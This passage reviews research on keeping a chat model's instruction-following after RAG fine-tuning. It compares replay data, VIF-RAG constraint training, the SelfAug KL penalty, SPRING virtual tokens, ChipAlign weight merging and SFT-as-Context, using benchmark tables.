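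Replay reduced Qwen's improvement on the CRAG benchmark from 21.9 to 19.3 points after CRAG training, and from 5.9 to 2.0 points after RAG-Instruct training. But after CRAG training, replay raised Qwen's scores on the three other tests with documents, by 1.7 points on ChatRAGBench, 2.4 on BioASQ and 3.1 on OmniEval. In Llama, replay raised the CRAG score by nearly 11 points after RAG-Instruct training, so it doesn't always reduce RAG performance.

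The general examples may not have been the best for protecting instruction-following. Huang and colleagues warn that MAGPIE depends heavily on the quality of what the model generates, but they don't describe any filtering. If Qwen's invented requests resembled those Xu and colleagues collected, most would have asked for information or advice, and few would have set a word limit or banned commas. Xu and colleagues used a system prompt to steer a model towards requests about mathematics or in Chinese, and a developer could do the same to get requests with format constraints.

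### PA-RAG's self-answered examples and domain labels

Bhushan and colleagues also had the model answer the general requests, but for PA-RAG they generated the requests with a published method instead of relying on the model to invent them. The requests covered categories such as code, mathematics, reasoning, extraction, safety and writing. These and Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers formed a "replay buffer", a store of general examples to mix with the new data.

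They also began every question about the manuals with the label "This query is with reference to IBM Redbooks". They intended the model to tie the new knowledge to the label and, when the label was absent, to behave more as it did before training. This resembles the earlier experiment in which labels in the system prompt kept two answer styles separate.

The clearest test of both additions used the models trained on questions about the first manual without documents:

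| Version of Mistral-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA, one correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.9 | 59.0 | 52.4 |
| Trained on the manual | 35.7 | 57.6 | 39.0 |
| With labels | 37.1 | 57.7 | 39.8 |
| With the buffer | 42.8 | 59.2 | 47.7 |
| With both | 41.7 | 58.7 | 48.1 |

The buffer restored the mathematics and MMLU scores completely and recovered about two-thirds of the loss on TruthfulQA. The labels recovered much less. Results for the second manual were similar, except that the labels alone lowered the GSM8K score by about a point.

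In the complete method, which trains on questions with documents, removing the buffer raised the average loss on the general benchmarks from 1.2 to 3.1 points. Removing the labels changed the average by only 0.1 points. The labels may have helped the model recall the manual, since the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in its replies fell from 77.6% to 76.5% without them. But when the labels were removed, one of the two judging models marked fewer answers correct and the other marked more.

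Bhushan and colleagues conclude that the buffer also helps the model read documents. When the search had found at least one passage from the right chapter, removing the buffer lowered the share of reference words from 80.3% to 79.2%, but one judge marked the same number of answers correct and the other marked two more correct. When the search failed, both judges marked three more answers correct without the buffer. Bhushan and colleagues suggest that a model memorises new facts better when it doesn't also have to practise old skills, but a difference of three answers out of about 167 is weak evidence for that.

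The experiment didn't include IFEval, so it shows that self-answered examples can protect knowledge and mathematical skill, but not whether they protect instruction-following. The paper also doesn't report the buffer's size, so we can't compare the amount of replay with the 1:9 mix.

### Adding format requests to RAG questions

MAGPIE and PA-RAG's buffer keep general examples separate from questions with documents. A model could learn from such a mixture to obey format requests in ordinary prompts and ignore them when there are documents. Dong and colleagues developed VIF-RAG to prevent this by putting constraints into both kinds of prompt. Their pipeline has five stages:

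1. One person writes 60 short instructions, 15 for each of four types: format, meaning and style, knowledge, and wording.
2. A program combines them into requests with two or three constraints, or into tasks to complete in order. GPT-4 scores how well the parts fit together, and the program discards anything below 8 out of 10. For example, no one can avoid the letter "i" while using words that end in "-ing".
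3. GPT-4 rewrites the instructions to produce more of them. For each one, it also writes several small checking programs and test cases. If the instruction is to write at least 30 words, the programs count words. An instruction survives only if at least one program succeeds on more than half of the cases and at least one case succeeds with more than half of the programs.
4. The pipeline pairs the surviving instructions with questions from ShareGPT conversations and from four question-answering datasets. Each question from those datasets comes with three retrieved Wikipedia passages.
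5. GPT-4 writes several answers to each combined request, and the checking programs test them. The pipeline drops a request if no answer passes more than half of its checks, or if GPT-4 decides that the question and constraint conflict, as with a biography of Barack Obama in under ten tokens.

The resulting dataset has more than 100,000 examples. The Oberoi question might appear in it with an instruction to answer in at least 30 words in lower case, so "Delhi" would no longer be an acceptable target answer.

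Dong and colleagues compared models trained on this dataset with ones trained on their ordinary mixture of chats and RAG questions. These are the scores, with the ordinary mixture first, including those on FollowRAG, their benchmark of constraints in prompts with documents:

| Model | Constraints met, with documents | Answer score, with documents | IFEval (strict, prompt-level) |
|---|---|---|---|
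| Mistral-7B | 19.3 → 47.4 | 58.3 → 57.0 | 23.3 → 34.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 14.7 → 36.2 | 54.9 → 56.1 | 36.4 → 42.3 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 19.8 → 39.2 | 56.1 → 58.1 | 38.4 → 46.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 15.0 → 42.2 | 64.6 → 64.9 | 32.5 → 37.0 |

After VIF-RAG training, all four models met at least 19 percentage points more of the constraints when given documents, and their answers remained about as accurate. The answer scores come from samples of 100 questions per dataset, so changes of a point or two mean little. Adding the first passage lowered the models' constraint scores by less than 3% after VIF-RAG training, compared with more than 6% after ordinary training.

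The models still failed most prompts. Mistral met every constraint in 27.1% of them under loose scoring, up from 7.5%. When asked for the colours of the Dallas Cowboys in lower case and JSON format, the ordinary model replied "Royal blue". The VIF-RAG model listed all five colours in a JSON object, but used capital letters.

The test also favours VIF-RAG. FollowRAG draws its questions from the same four datasets as the training data. The checking programs in stage 3 probably also favour the kind of constraint that FollowRAG and IFEval measure, because a program can check a word count much more easily than a friendly tone. Dong and colleagues looked for test prompts copied into the training data and found only three near-matches for FollowRAG and none for IFEval. The models therefore weren't just repeating memorised answers, although they had been trained on very similar tasks.

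To find out which stages mattered, Dong and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained Mistral. The FollowRAG scores here cover only Natural Questions, one of the four datasets:

| Version | Constraints met, with documents | Answer score, with documents | IFEval (loose, prompt-level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete VIF-RAG | 51.6 | 56.5 | 41.0 |
| Without program checks | 43.5 | 56.1 | 33.2 |
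| Without conflict checks | 47.6 | 46.2 | 38.4 |

(The ablation table seems to have the two IFEval headings the wrong way round. The figures here follow the paper's main results.)

Removing the program checks reduced constraint-following the most, on both FollowRAG and IFEval. The model trained without them still met 43.5% of the constraints, compared with 21.0% for the model trained on the ordinary mixture and tested on the same questions. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from something other than the checks, most likely the constraints themselves and GPT-4's answers to them. The conflict checks mattered more for accuracy, perhaps because a model trained on impossible requests learns to follow the format even when that makes the answer wrong.

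### Preserving a skill or teaching it

VIF-RAG is hard to compare with replay because its four base models learned from GPT-4, a much stronger model, and had no earlier instruction training to preserve. Their knowledge scores also rose. Mistral's MMLU score, for example, was 44.5% before training, 32.1% after the ordinary mixture and 49.6% after VIF-RAG. Replay alone would at best have kept that score near 44.5%.

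Open models can take GPT-4's place. When Dong and colleagues used them to train Qwen1.5-7B, the share of constraints it met when given documents rose from 36.2% to 39.0% with Qwen2-72B and to 40.6% with Llama3-70B. IFEval scores were 2 to 5 points lower than with GPT-4. But both open models are about ten times the size of Qwen1.5-7B, so it could still have learned new skills from their answers.

The studies also tested different abilities. This table shows the gain over the same training without the added examples or constraints:

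| Added material | Ordinary instruction-following (IFEval) | Instruction-following with documents | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGPIE examples | +0.6 to +9.2 | Not tested | −0.4 to −0.2 (Qwen only) |
| PA-RAG's buffer, training without documents | Not tested | Not tested | +1.6 to +3.3 |
| VIF-RAG's constraints and answers | +4.5 to +11.3 | +19.4 to +28.1 | +4.4 to +17.5 |

MAGPIE could not have helped much with knowledge, because Qwen had hardly lost any. Its examples contain no documents, and it is unknown whether training on them helps a model follow format requests when the prompt contains documents. VIF-RAG improved all three abilities, but no one appears to have tried it on a chat model that already follows instructions well. Training such a model on GPT-4's unfamiliar answers might weaken behaviour it had already learned.

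Combining the methods would suit that case better. The developer could add checkable constraints to the RAG questions, have the original chat model answer them, and keep only answers that pass the programs' checks and agree with the documents. The model would then practise following instructions using answers in its own words. If it followed instructions better than after ordinary RAG training, the improvement would be much easier to interpret as preservation of its existing ability, since no stronger model would have supplied the answers.

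### How much to mix in

Huang and colleagues tried only one ratio, so it isn't clear whether Qwen would have kept more of its instruction-following with more MAGPIE examples. Kotha and Liang varied the share of replay and often found that a wide range helped, which suggests that developers don't need to find an exact value. But the best share depended on the data. Code, which was almost absent from their general text, tolerated less replay than mathematics or instructions, so prompts full of retrieved web pages might also need a different ratio from short questions.

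More replay also takes more compute. If a fraction ρ of the training steps uses general examples and the amount of RAG data stays the same, training takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps as it would without replay. A fraction of 0.1 adds about 11% more steps, and a fraction of 0.5 doubles them. Generating the general examples takes additional compute.

Very small models may not have the capacity for both old and new skills. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, before fine-tuning it on Spanish. The model couldn't reach the target loss on Spanish when the penalty for changing its old predictions was strong, and it forgot much of its English when the penalty was weak. Models that were larger or had been trained on less text could learn Spanish with much less forgetting.

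## Does limiting how far the model can change prevent the loss?

A developer can leave the training data unchanged and penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, instead of rewriting the answers or adding general examples. SelfAug, which Huang and colleagues proposed, penalises changes in the model's predictions on the prompt. After CRAG training, it recovered 72 of the 125 IFEval prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had lost, more than either MAGPIE or SDFT. But no Qwen model recovered fully, and the largest still had about two-thirds of its loss.

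Other methods keep the original weights and use them again after training. Two of them restored IFEval scores almost completely, but only one of those results comes from a RAG-trained model.

### How SelfAug works

SelfAug uses the predictions that a model makes at every position in its prompt, which ordinary RAG training never scores. It compares them with the original model's predictions:

1. The original model reads a training prompt, including its documents, and computes its output distribution at each prompt token.
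2. The model in training does the same.
3. The training program calculates the KL divergence between the two sets of distributions.
4. The program multiplies this divergence by a weight, α, and adds the result to the ordinary loss on the answer.

L = L(answer) + α · KL(tuned, original)

The penalty starts at zero and grows only as the model's predictions on the prompts change.

In the Oberoi example, training lowered the loss on "Delhi" from 1.61 to 0.69, and the two models' predictions differed by 0.234 nats. If the divergence averaged 0.234 nats over the whole prompt, an α of 0.5 would add about 0.117 to the loss, for a total of 0.81. That is still well below 1.61, so training would still favor learning the answer. The total would be even lower if the model answered equally well with less drift.

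The 0.234 nats came from the last token of the prompt alone, where the model predicts how its answer will begin. A penalty on every prompt token therefore slightly discourages the switch from "The" to "Delhi". But if the penalty is averaged over 2,000 prompt tokens, that position would add only about 0.00006 to the loss.

The penalty doesn't cover the rest of the answer, so training can still change it. The model can predict the web pages about hotels as before and still learn to answer "Delhi". If the penalty applied only to the first answer token, with α at 0.5, training would stop raising the probability of "Delhi" at about 0.77, because beyond that the penalty would grow faster than the answer loss fell. If the original model had given "Delhi" a probability of only 0.01, the limit would be about 0.45. Huang and colleagues expect this kind of interference, but they report no run with the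 penalty on answer tokens.

### How much instruction-following SelfAug preserved

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The weight penalty in the table is a rival method that restricts LoRA's matrices directly.

| Benchmark | Original | CRAG, LoRA | CRAG, SelfAug | CRAG, weight penalty | RAG-Instruct, LoRA | RAG-Instruct, SelfAug | RAG-Instruct, weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
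| IFEval | 71.90 | 48.80 | 62.11 | 63.77 | 63.77 | 68.02 | 73.20 |
| CRAG | −13.11 | 8.76 | 10.94 | 2.40 | −7.19 | −6.22 | −11.99 |
| ChatRAGBench | 24.04 | 31.90 | 34.46 | 33.77 | 34.82 | 35.44 | 29.16 |
| BioASQ | 66.76 | 59.70 | 65.00 | 62.35 | 66.47 | 70.00 | 64.41 |
| OmniEval | 66.05 | 51.64 | 57.30 | 49.53 | 66.62 | 67.58 | 66.84 |

After RAG-Instruct training, SelfAug recovered 23 of the 44 IFEval prompts the model had lost. The share was similar after CRAG training (72 of 125), but a gain of 23 prompts is borderline given the noise in a 541-prompt test.

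SelfAug also scored higher than plain LoRA on all four tests with documents, whichever dataset the model had trained on, although restricting a model might be expected to slow its learning. The penalty may have kept the model from fitting one dataset too closely, which would explain why, after training on CRAG, the gain over plain LoRA was larger on BioASQ and OmniEval than on CRAG itself. Even so, the model's OmniEval score was still almost 9 points lower than before training.

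The benefit varied widely with model size. This table covers the Qwen2.5 models after CRAG training:

| Parameters | IFEval, original | IFEval, LoRA | IFEval, SelfAug | Share of loss recovered | CRAG, LoRA → SelfAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 61.37 | 49.54 | 57.86 | 70% | 6.37 → 7.19 |
| 7 billion | 71.90 | 48.80 | 62.11 | 58% | 8.76 → 11.24 |
| 14 billion | 79.67 | 45.84 | 67.47 | 64% | 14.31 → 15.81 |
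| 32 billion | 77.45 | 60.81 | 75.60 | 89% | 17.98 → 19.10 |
| 72 billion | 83.73 | 52.87 | 62.85 | 32% | 19.92 → 19.93 |

The 32-billion-parameter model ended within 2 points of its original score, while the 72-billion-parameter model remained 21 points below its own. Size alone can't explain this, since the second-largest model recovered best. The value of α, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.5 unless they stated otherwise, may have suited some models better than others. A heavier penalty might have protected the largest model more.

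For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SelfAug had no clear advantage over the other methods in preserving instruction-following. After RAG-Instruct training, the model scored 69.50% on IFEval whether it was trained with SelfAug, the weight penalty or MAGPIE, compared with 64.33% for plain LoRA. After CRAG training, every method scored within 3 points of plain LoRA, which had lowered instruction-following only slightly.

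The difference for Llama was on the CRAG benchmark, where plain LoRA training on RAG-Instruct lowered its score from −8.24 to −22.47, while SelfAug raised it to 0.75. More refusals could account for much of this improvement.

### The strength, location and cost of the penalty

Raising α protects more of the model's instruction-following, but Huang and colleagues found that setting it too high hurt performance on the RAG task. They recommend a value between 0.3 and 0.5.

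This recommendation balances RAG performance against general abilities, so it was evidently chosen with both in mind. If the learning rate for plain LoRA was chosen only for its RAG score, the comparison favours SelfAug. Tuning both methods for the same balance would make the comparison fairer.

Their penalties on changes inside the network barely helped, whichever part they covered:

| What the penalty covered | IFEval after CRAG training |
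|---|---|
| Nothing (plain LoRA) | 48.80 |
| One part of the attention layers (four versions) | 47.13 to 50.09 |
| All parts of the attention layers | 50.46 |
| Feed-forward layers | 51.02 |
| All layers | 49.35 |
| Output distribution on the prompt (SelfAug) | 62.11 |

The model trained with the best internal penalty followed the instructions in 12 more prompts than plain LoRA, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Huang and colleagues say these penalties fail because internal values mix relevant and irrelevant information, and because forcing a model to reproduce every layer's computations restricts it too much. The second explanation doesn't fit the scores, because a model that was too restricted would have kept its instruction-following.

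SelfAug needs one extra forward pass per training example, in which the original model processes the prompt. A backward pass usually takes one to two times as much computation as a forward pass, so the extra pass should increase training computation by roughly a third to a half. With LoRA, the training program can get the original predictions by leaving out the correction BA, so it doesn't need a second copy of the model in memory. Full fine-tuning does need a second copy, and Huang and colleagues did little testing of SelfAug with it because of the computing resources required. SelfAug doesn't add any computation when the trained model is used.

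Long prompts require more computation, because the comparison covers the whole vocabulary at every position. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, each model produces 1.2 billion probabilities. Huang and colleagues warn that prompts of more than 32,000 tokens may require too much computation, and suggest comparing only the most important tokens. They haven't tested this, and it isn't clear that the tokens most important for answering the question are also the best for protecting instruction-following.

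### Penalising the weights instead

The weight penalty in the first table, which Huang and colleagues call Orthogonal Loss, pushes LoRA's correction toward right angles with the original weights. It is meant to store the new task in directions the original weights barely use, so that learning it interferes less with old skills. The penalty adds almost no computation.

It preserved Qwen's IFEval score at least as well as SelfAug, but the model learned less of the RAG task. This trade-off was most pronounced after RAG-Instruct training, where the IFEval score ended slightly above the original model's, but the CRAG score rose by only 1.1 points and the gain on ChatRAGBench was about half that of plain LoRA.

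Part of the reason may be that the rows of a square, full-rank matrix already span every available direction, so only a zero correction can be at right angles to all of them. If the penalty compares LoRA's directions with the whole matrix, it will mostly keep the correction small. Huang and colleagues don't give the exact formula, so it's unclear whether the penalty works this way.

They report only one strength for the weight penalty. A weaker penalty might have let the model learn more of the RAG task and lose more instruction-following, bringing its results close to SelfAug's. A proper comparison would require training several models with each method, at different strengths, and checking which method kept the higher IFEval score at the same CRAG score.

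### A KL penalty that stopped the training from working

In *CTRL-RAG*, Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found that a KL penalty made their RAG training collapse. They used reinforcement learning with a reward for relying on the documents. To calculate the reward, the training program removes the most important supporting document and measures how far the log-probability of the model's answer falls. If the model gives "Delhi" a probability of 0.9 with all three Oberoi documents and 0.2 without the first, the fall is ln(0.9/0.2), or about 1.50. The program ignores falls of less than 1 and divides the rest by the square root of the answer's length, so that answers don't get a higher reward just for being longer.

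The standard version of the training algorithm that Tan and colleagues used penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. They tried four weights for this penalty, from 0.01 to 0.05. Each time, training collapsed within 20 steps, with rewards falling or the model writing garbled or repetitive text. Training worked when they left the penalty out.

They attribute the collapse to a conflict between the reward, which encourages the model to give its answer a higher probability when it has the documents, and the penalty, which discourages any change in that probability. But combining a reward with a KL penalty always creates some conflict of this kind, and a penalty for moving away from a fluent reference model should make garbled text less likely. Something else, such as the scale of the rewards, may have contributed.

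The result supports Huang and colleagues' expectation that a penalty on answers hinders learning. It isn't direct evidence against SelfAug, because this penalty applied to the answers that the model generated, while SelfAug's applies to the prompt. Tan and colleagues didn't test instruction-following. Their models also started from base versions of Qwen3, with supervised training on questions and documents before the reinforcement learning, so they had no earlier instruction training to protect.

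### Training an add-on and leaving the model alone

*One Token Can Help!* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPRING, a method that leaves the model's original weights unchanged. It trains only a set of virtual tokens, which the model reads between the documents and the question. In Mistral-7B, an ordinary token enters the model as a list of 4,096 numbers. A virtual token is a list of the same length that doesn't correspond to any word, and training sets its numbers directly. Fifty virtual tokens have 204,800 trainable numbers in total, equal to about 0.003% of the model's weights.

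The position of the virtual tokens matters because each token can draw only on earlier ones. When Zhu and colleagues put the virtual tokens before the documents, the average exact-match score on nine question sets was 6.5%, compared with 34.4% when they put them after. They trained with a random number of virtual tokens each time, so a developer can later choose any number from 1 to 50. Even one virtual token improved the answers considerably.

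With all 50 SPRING tokens, Mistral-7B-Instruct got an average of 28.4% of answers exactly right on 12 question sets, compared with 19.8% with a hand-written prompt and 30.8% with LoRA. SPRING therefore achieved most of LoRA's improvement over the hand-written prompt.

Software can leave the virtual tokens out when a request comes without documents, and the model is then exactly the original. Zhu and colleagues compared it in this state with the LoRA-trained version:

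| Test | SPRING with its tokens removed | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (8 worked examples in the prompt) | 31.89 | 17.33 |
| CommonsenseQA (no examples) | 63.80 | 55.45 |
| CommonsenseQA (4 examples) | 67.07 | 59.87 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 82.97 | 79.30 |
| MMLU (no examples) | 53.62 | 51.30 |
| MMLU (5 examples) | 54.96 | 48.76 |

The left column is the original model's score, so the table shows how much LoRA lowered the scores. The school mathematics score fell by nearly half, while MMLU fell by 2 to 6 points. In seven of the eight training sets, the answers averaged only about 4 to 6 tokens. The uneven loss resembles the one Huang and colleagues found after CRAG training, but Zhu and colleagues didn't use IFEval.

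The LoRA-trained model did become very sensitive to the wording of the instruction. It answered well when the prompt contained the instruction from its training examples or a shortened version of it. A paraphrase lowered its score substantially, and without any instruction it did worse than the original model. SPRING's scores were similar in all four cases.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to LoRA, because LoRA is removable too. If a developer stores B and A separately instead of permanently adding them to the original matrices, software can apply the correction only to requests with documents. Qwen2.5-7B could then have kept its 71.90% on IFEval after CRAG training, since IFEval's prompts contain no documents.

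A removable adapter protects the model's instruction-following only while the adapter is switched off. If someone asks where the Oberoi Group has its head office and wants at least 30 words in lower case, the system needs the adapter to read the documents, and the adapter may lead the model to answer just "Delhi", which breaks both instructions. Many RAG systems also run a search for every request. In those systems, the question about Rome in winter would arrive with travel pages attached, and the model would have to write its three bullet points with the adapter on.

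SPRING's virtual tokens could cause the same problem. Zhu and colleagues initialized them from an instruction that included the words "Only return the answer without any other words", then trained them mainly on short answers. The tokens may therefore act much like a constant instruction to be brief. No one appears to have tested whether a model with SPRING's tokens in use still follows a request for a longer answer or a particular format.

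SPRING needs little extra compute at inference because it adds at most 50 tokens to a prompt that may already contain thousands. Training still takes a fair amount of compute, despite the small number of trainable values, because each update involves the whole model. Three passes over the data took about 6.6 hours on eight GPUs.

### Merging the tuned model with the original

A developer can also combine two sets of weights after training. Deng, Bai and Ren (2024), in *ChipAlign*, merged chip-design models with general models that follow instructions well. They tested two kinds of chip-design model, only one of which had RAG training.

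The RAG-trained models started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat. Deng and colleagues trained them with LoRA for 20 passes over about 2,000 questions on OpenROAD, a chip-design tool, each with the document passage that contained the answer. They measured IFEval for the Llama model:

| Llama-3-8B version | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.5 | 75.4 |
| After RAG training | 60.0 | 64.6 |
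| Merged | 69.9 | 74.1 |

These are prompt-level scores. The middle row is independent evidence that RAG training can weaken instruction-following in a chat model. Its loss of 10.8 points under loose scoring is close to the 11.5 points that Huang and colleagues found for the same Llama model after RAG-Instruct training. The original model's loose score is also close to their starting figure of 75.87%, so they probably used loose scoring too.

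The merged model recovered almost all of the loss under loose scoring, and under strict scoring it scored higher than the original model. It also kept the skill it had gained from RAG training. On 90 OpenROAD questions with the correct passage, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer in the same order, was 0.308 for the original model, 0.342 after RAG training and 0.383 after merging. Qwen showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.305, 0.338 and 0.369, but Deng and colleagues give no IFEval score for it.

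They combine the weights by geodesic interpolation. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points on a curved surface. For each pair of matching matrices, the method works like this:

1. Treat all the numbers in each matrix as the coordinates of one point, and scale each point so that it lies at distance 1 from the origin. Both points are now on the surface of a sphere.
2. Find the angle Θ between them.
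3. Move a chosen fraction λ of the way along the arc from the general model to the chip model.
4. Scale the result back up, to a size between those of the two original matrices.

The formula for the third step is

merged = [sin(λΘ)/sin Θ] · chip + [sin((1−λ)Θ)/sin Θ] · general

where "chip" and "general" are the scaled matrices. With λ at 0.6, the value Deng and colleagues recommend, two matrices 60 degrees apart get weights of 0.68 and 0.47. If the matrices are almost identical, the weights are very close to 0.6 and 0.4, which is an ordinary weighted average.

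LoRA's correction is usually small compared with the matrix it modifies, so a LoRA-trained model and its original should be almost identical in this sense. The merged matrix is then approximately

W ≈ W₀ + 0.6 BA

Merging a LoRA model with its original is nearly the same as reducing the adapter to 60% of its strength, which any developer who has kept the adapter separate can try in minutes. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, averaging the Llama weights equally gave a ROUGE-L score of 0.365. Some of the difference from 0.383 may come from the 50% mix rather than the lack of a curved path.

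The method may work slightly less well than these results suggest, because Deng and colleagues compared values of λ on the OpenROAD benchmark, found that 0.6 worked best, and reported scores on the same benchmark. The Llama model also lost much less of its instruction-following ability than Qwen2.5-7B did on CRAG, and no one appears to have tried merging on a model with a loss as large as Qwen's.

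The other chip-design model, ChipNeMo, has 70 billion parameters. Its developers trained Llama-2's base version on 24 billion tokens of chip-design text and code and then on about 57,000 instruction examples. Nothing in Deng and colleagues' description suggests RAG training. ChipNeMo passed 27.9% of IFEval prompts under strict scoring, compared with 43.2% for Llama-2-70B-Chat, but this gap doesn't measure forgetting because ChipNeMo wasn't trained from the chat model.

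The merged model passed 54.3%, more than either of the two models it combined. Deng and colleagues suggest that those models had learned from different instruction data and that merging combined the benefits. The merged model also did best on a test of 39 questions from hardware engineers, which came with retrieved passages and several instructions. When each question stood alone, GPT-4 gave it an average score of 74.25 out of 100, compared with 66.75 for ChipNeMo and 57.00 for the chat model. The test is small, but few others combine documents with instructions.

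Merging took 10 minutes for the smaller models and 43 minutes for the largest, on an ordinary 48-core processor. The result is a single model of the usual size, so answering a question takes no more computation than before. The two models must have the same architecture.

### Giving the tuned model's answer to the original

The two models can also work in sequence. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), the tuned model answers the request first. The original model then receives the request, that answer and an instruction to keep the answer unless it contains a definite error or breaks an explicit requirement. If the tuned model answered the Rome question with "Mild weather and fewer tourists", the original model could rewrite the answer as a list because the required bullet points were missing.

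Tang and colleagues tested 19 pairs of models tuned for mathematics, programming or estimating the nutritional content of meals. None had RAG training. These are averages over eight pairs for each of the first two tasks:

| Tuned for | Test | Original | Tuned | Both in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | IFEval (strict, prompt-level) | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
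| Programming | IFEval (strict, prompt-level) | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Programming | LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |

The combination kept nearly all of the new skill and nearly all of the instruction-following, even after a drop of 30 points. It also restored most of the lost reading comprehension. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a supplied text, the programming models had fallen from 95.9% to 62.2%, and the combination scored 93.1%.

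A removable adapter lets a system switch between the original and tuned models, but switching can't satisfy requests that need both models' skills in the same answer. Tang and colleagues used mathematics problems with format requirements and counted an answer as successful only if it was correct and met every requirement. The original models succeeded on 21.1% of problems and the tuned models on 15.1%. Always picking the better of the two answers would have raised success to 27.2%, while combining the models raised it to 30.7%.

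The original model has to be capable enough to make the correction. Tang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often returned only the final number and ignored the format requirements. The 32-billion-parameter version did this much less often. Repeating the request at the end of the prompt raised the share of answers that met every format requirement from 36.1% to 45.8%.

The original model can also rely too much on the first answer. In a test with models altered to comply with harmful requests, the original models complied 17% of the time on their own and 62% of the time when given an altered model's answer. A RAG system might have a similar problem with plausible mistakes. If the tuned model answered "Mumbai", the original might keep that answer even though the same prompt includes the document that names Delhi.

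The main drawback is the extra computation needed to generate a second answer. For mathematics and programming, the second answer added at most 13% to the number of generated tokens, but only because the tuned models first wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning. The nutrition models wrote about 415 tokens per English request, and the original models then wrote about 823 more. The percentage increase would be even larger for RAG-trained models that answer in a few words.

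Both models also have to process the retrieved documents, which roughly doubles the computation for a long prompt. A developer could reduce this computation by using the second step only when a request contains a format requirement, but the system would then need a reliable way to recognise one.
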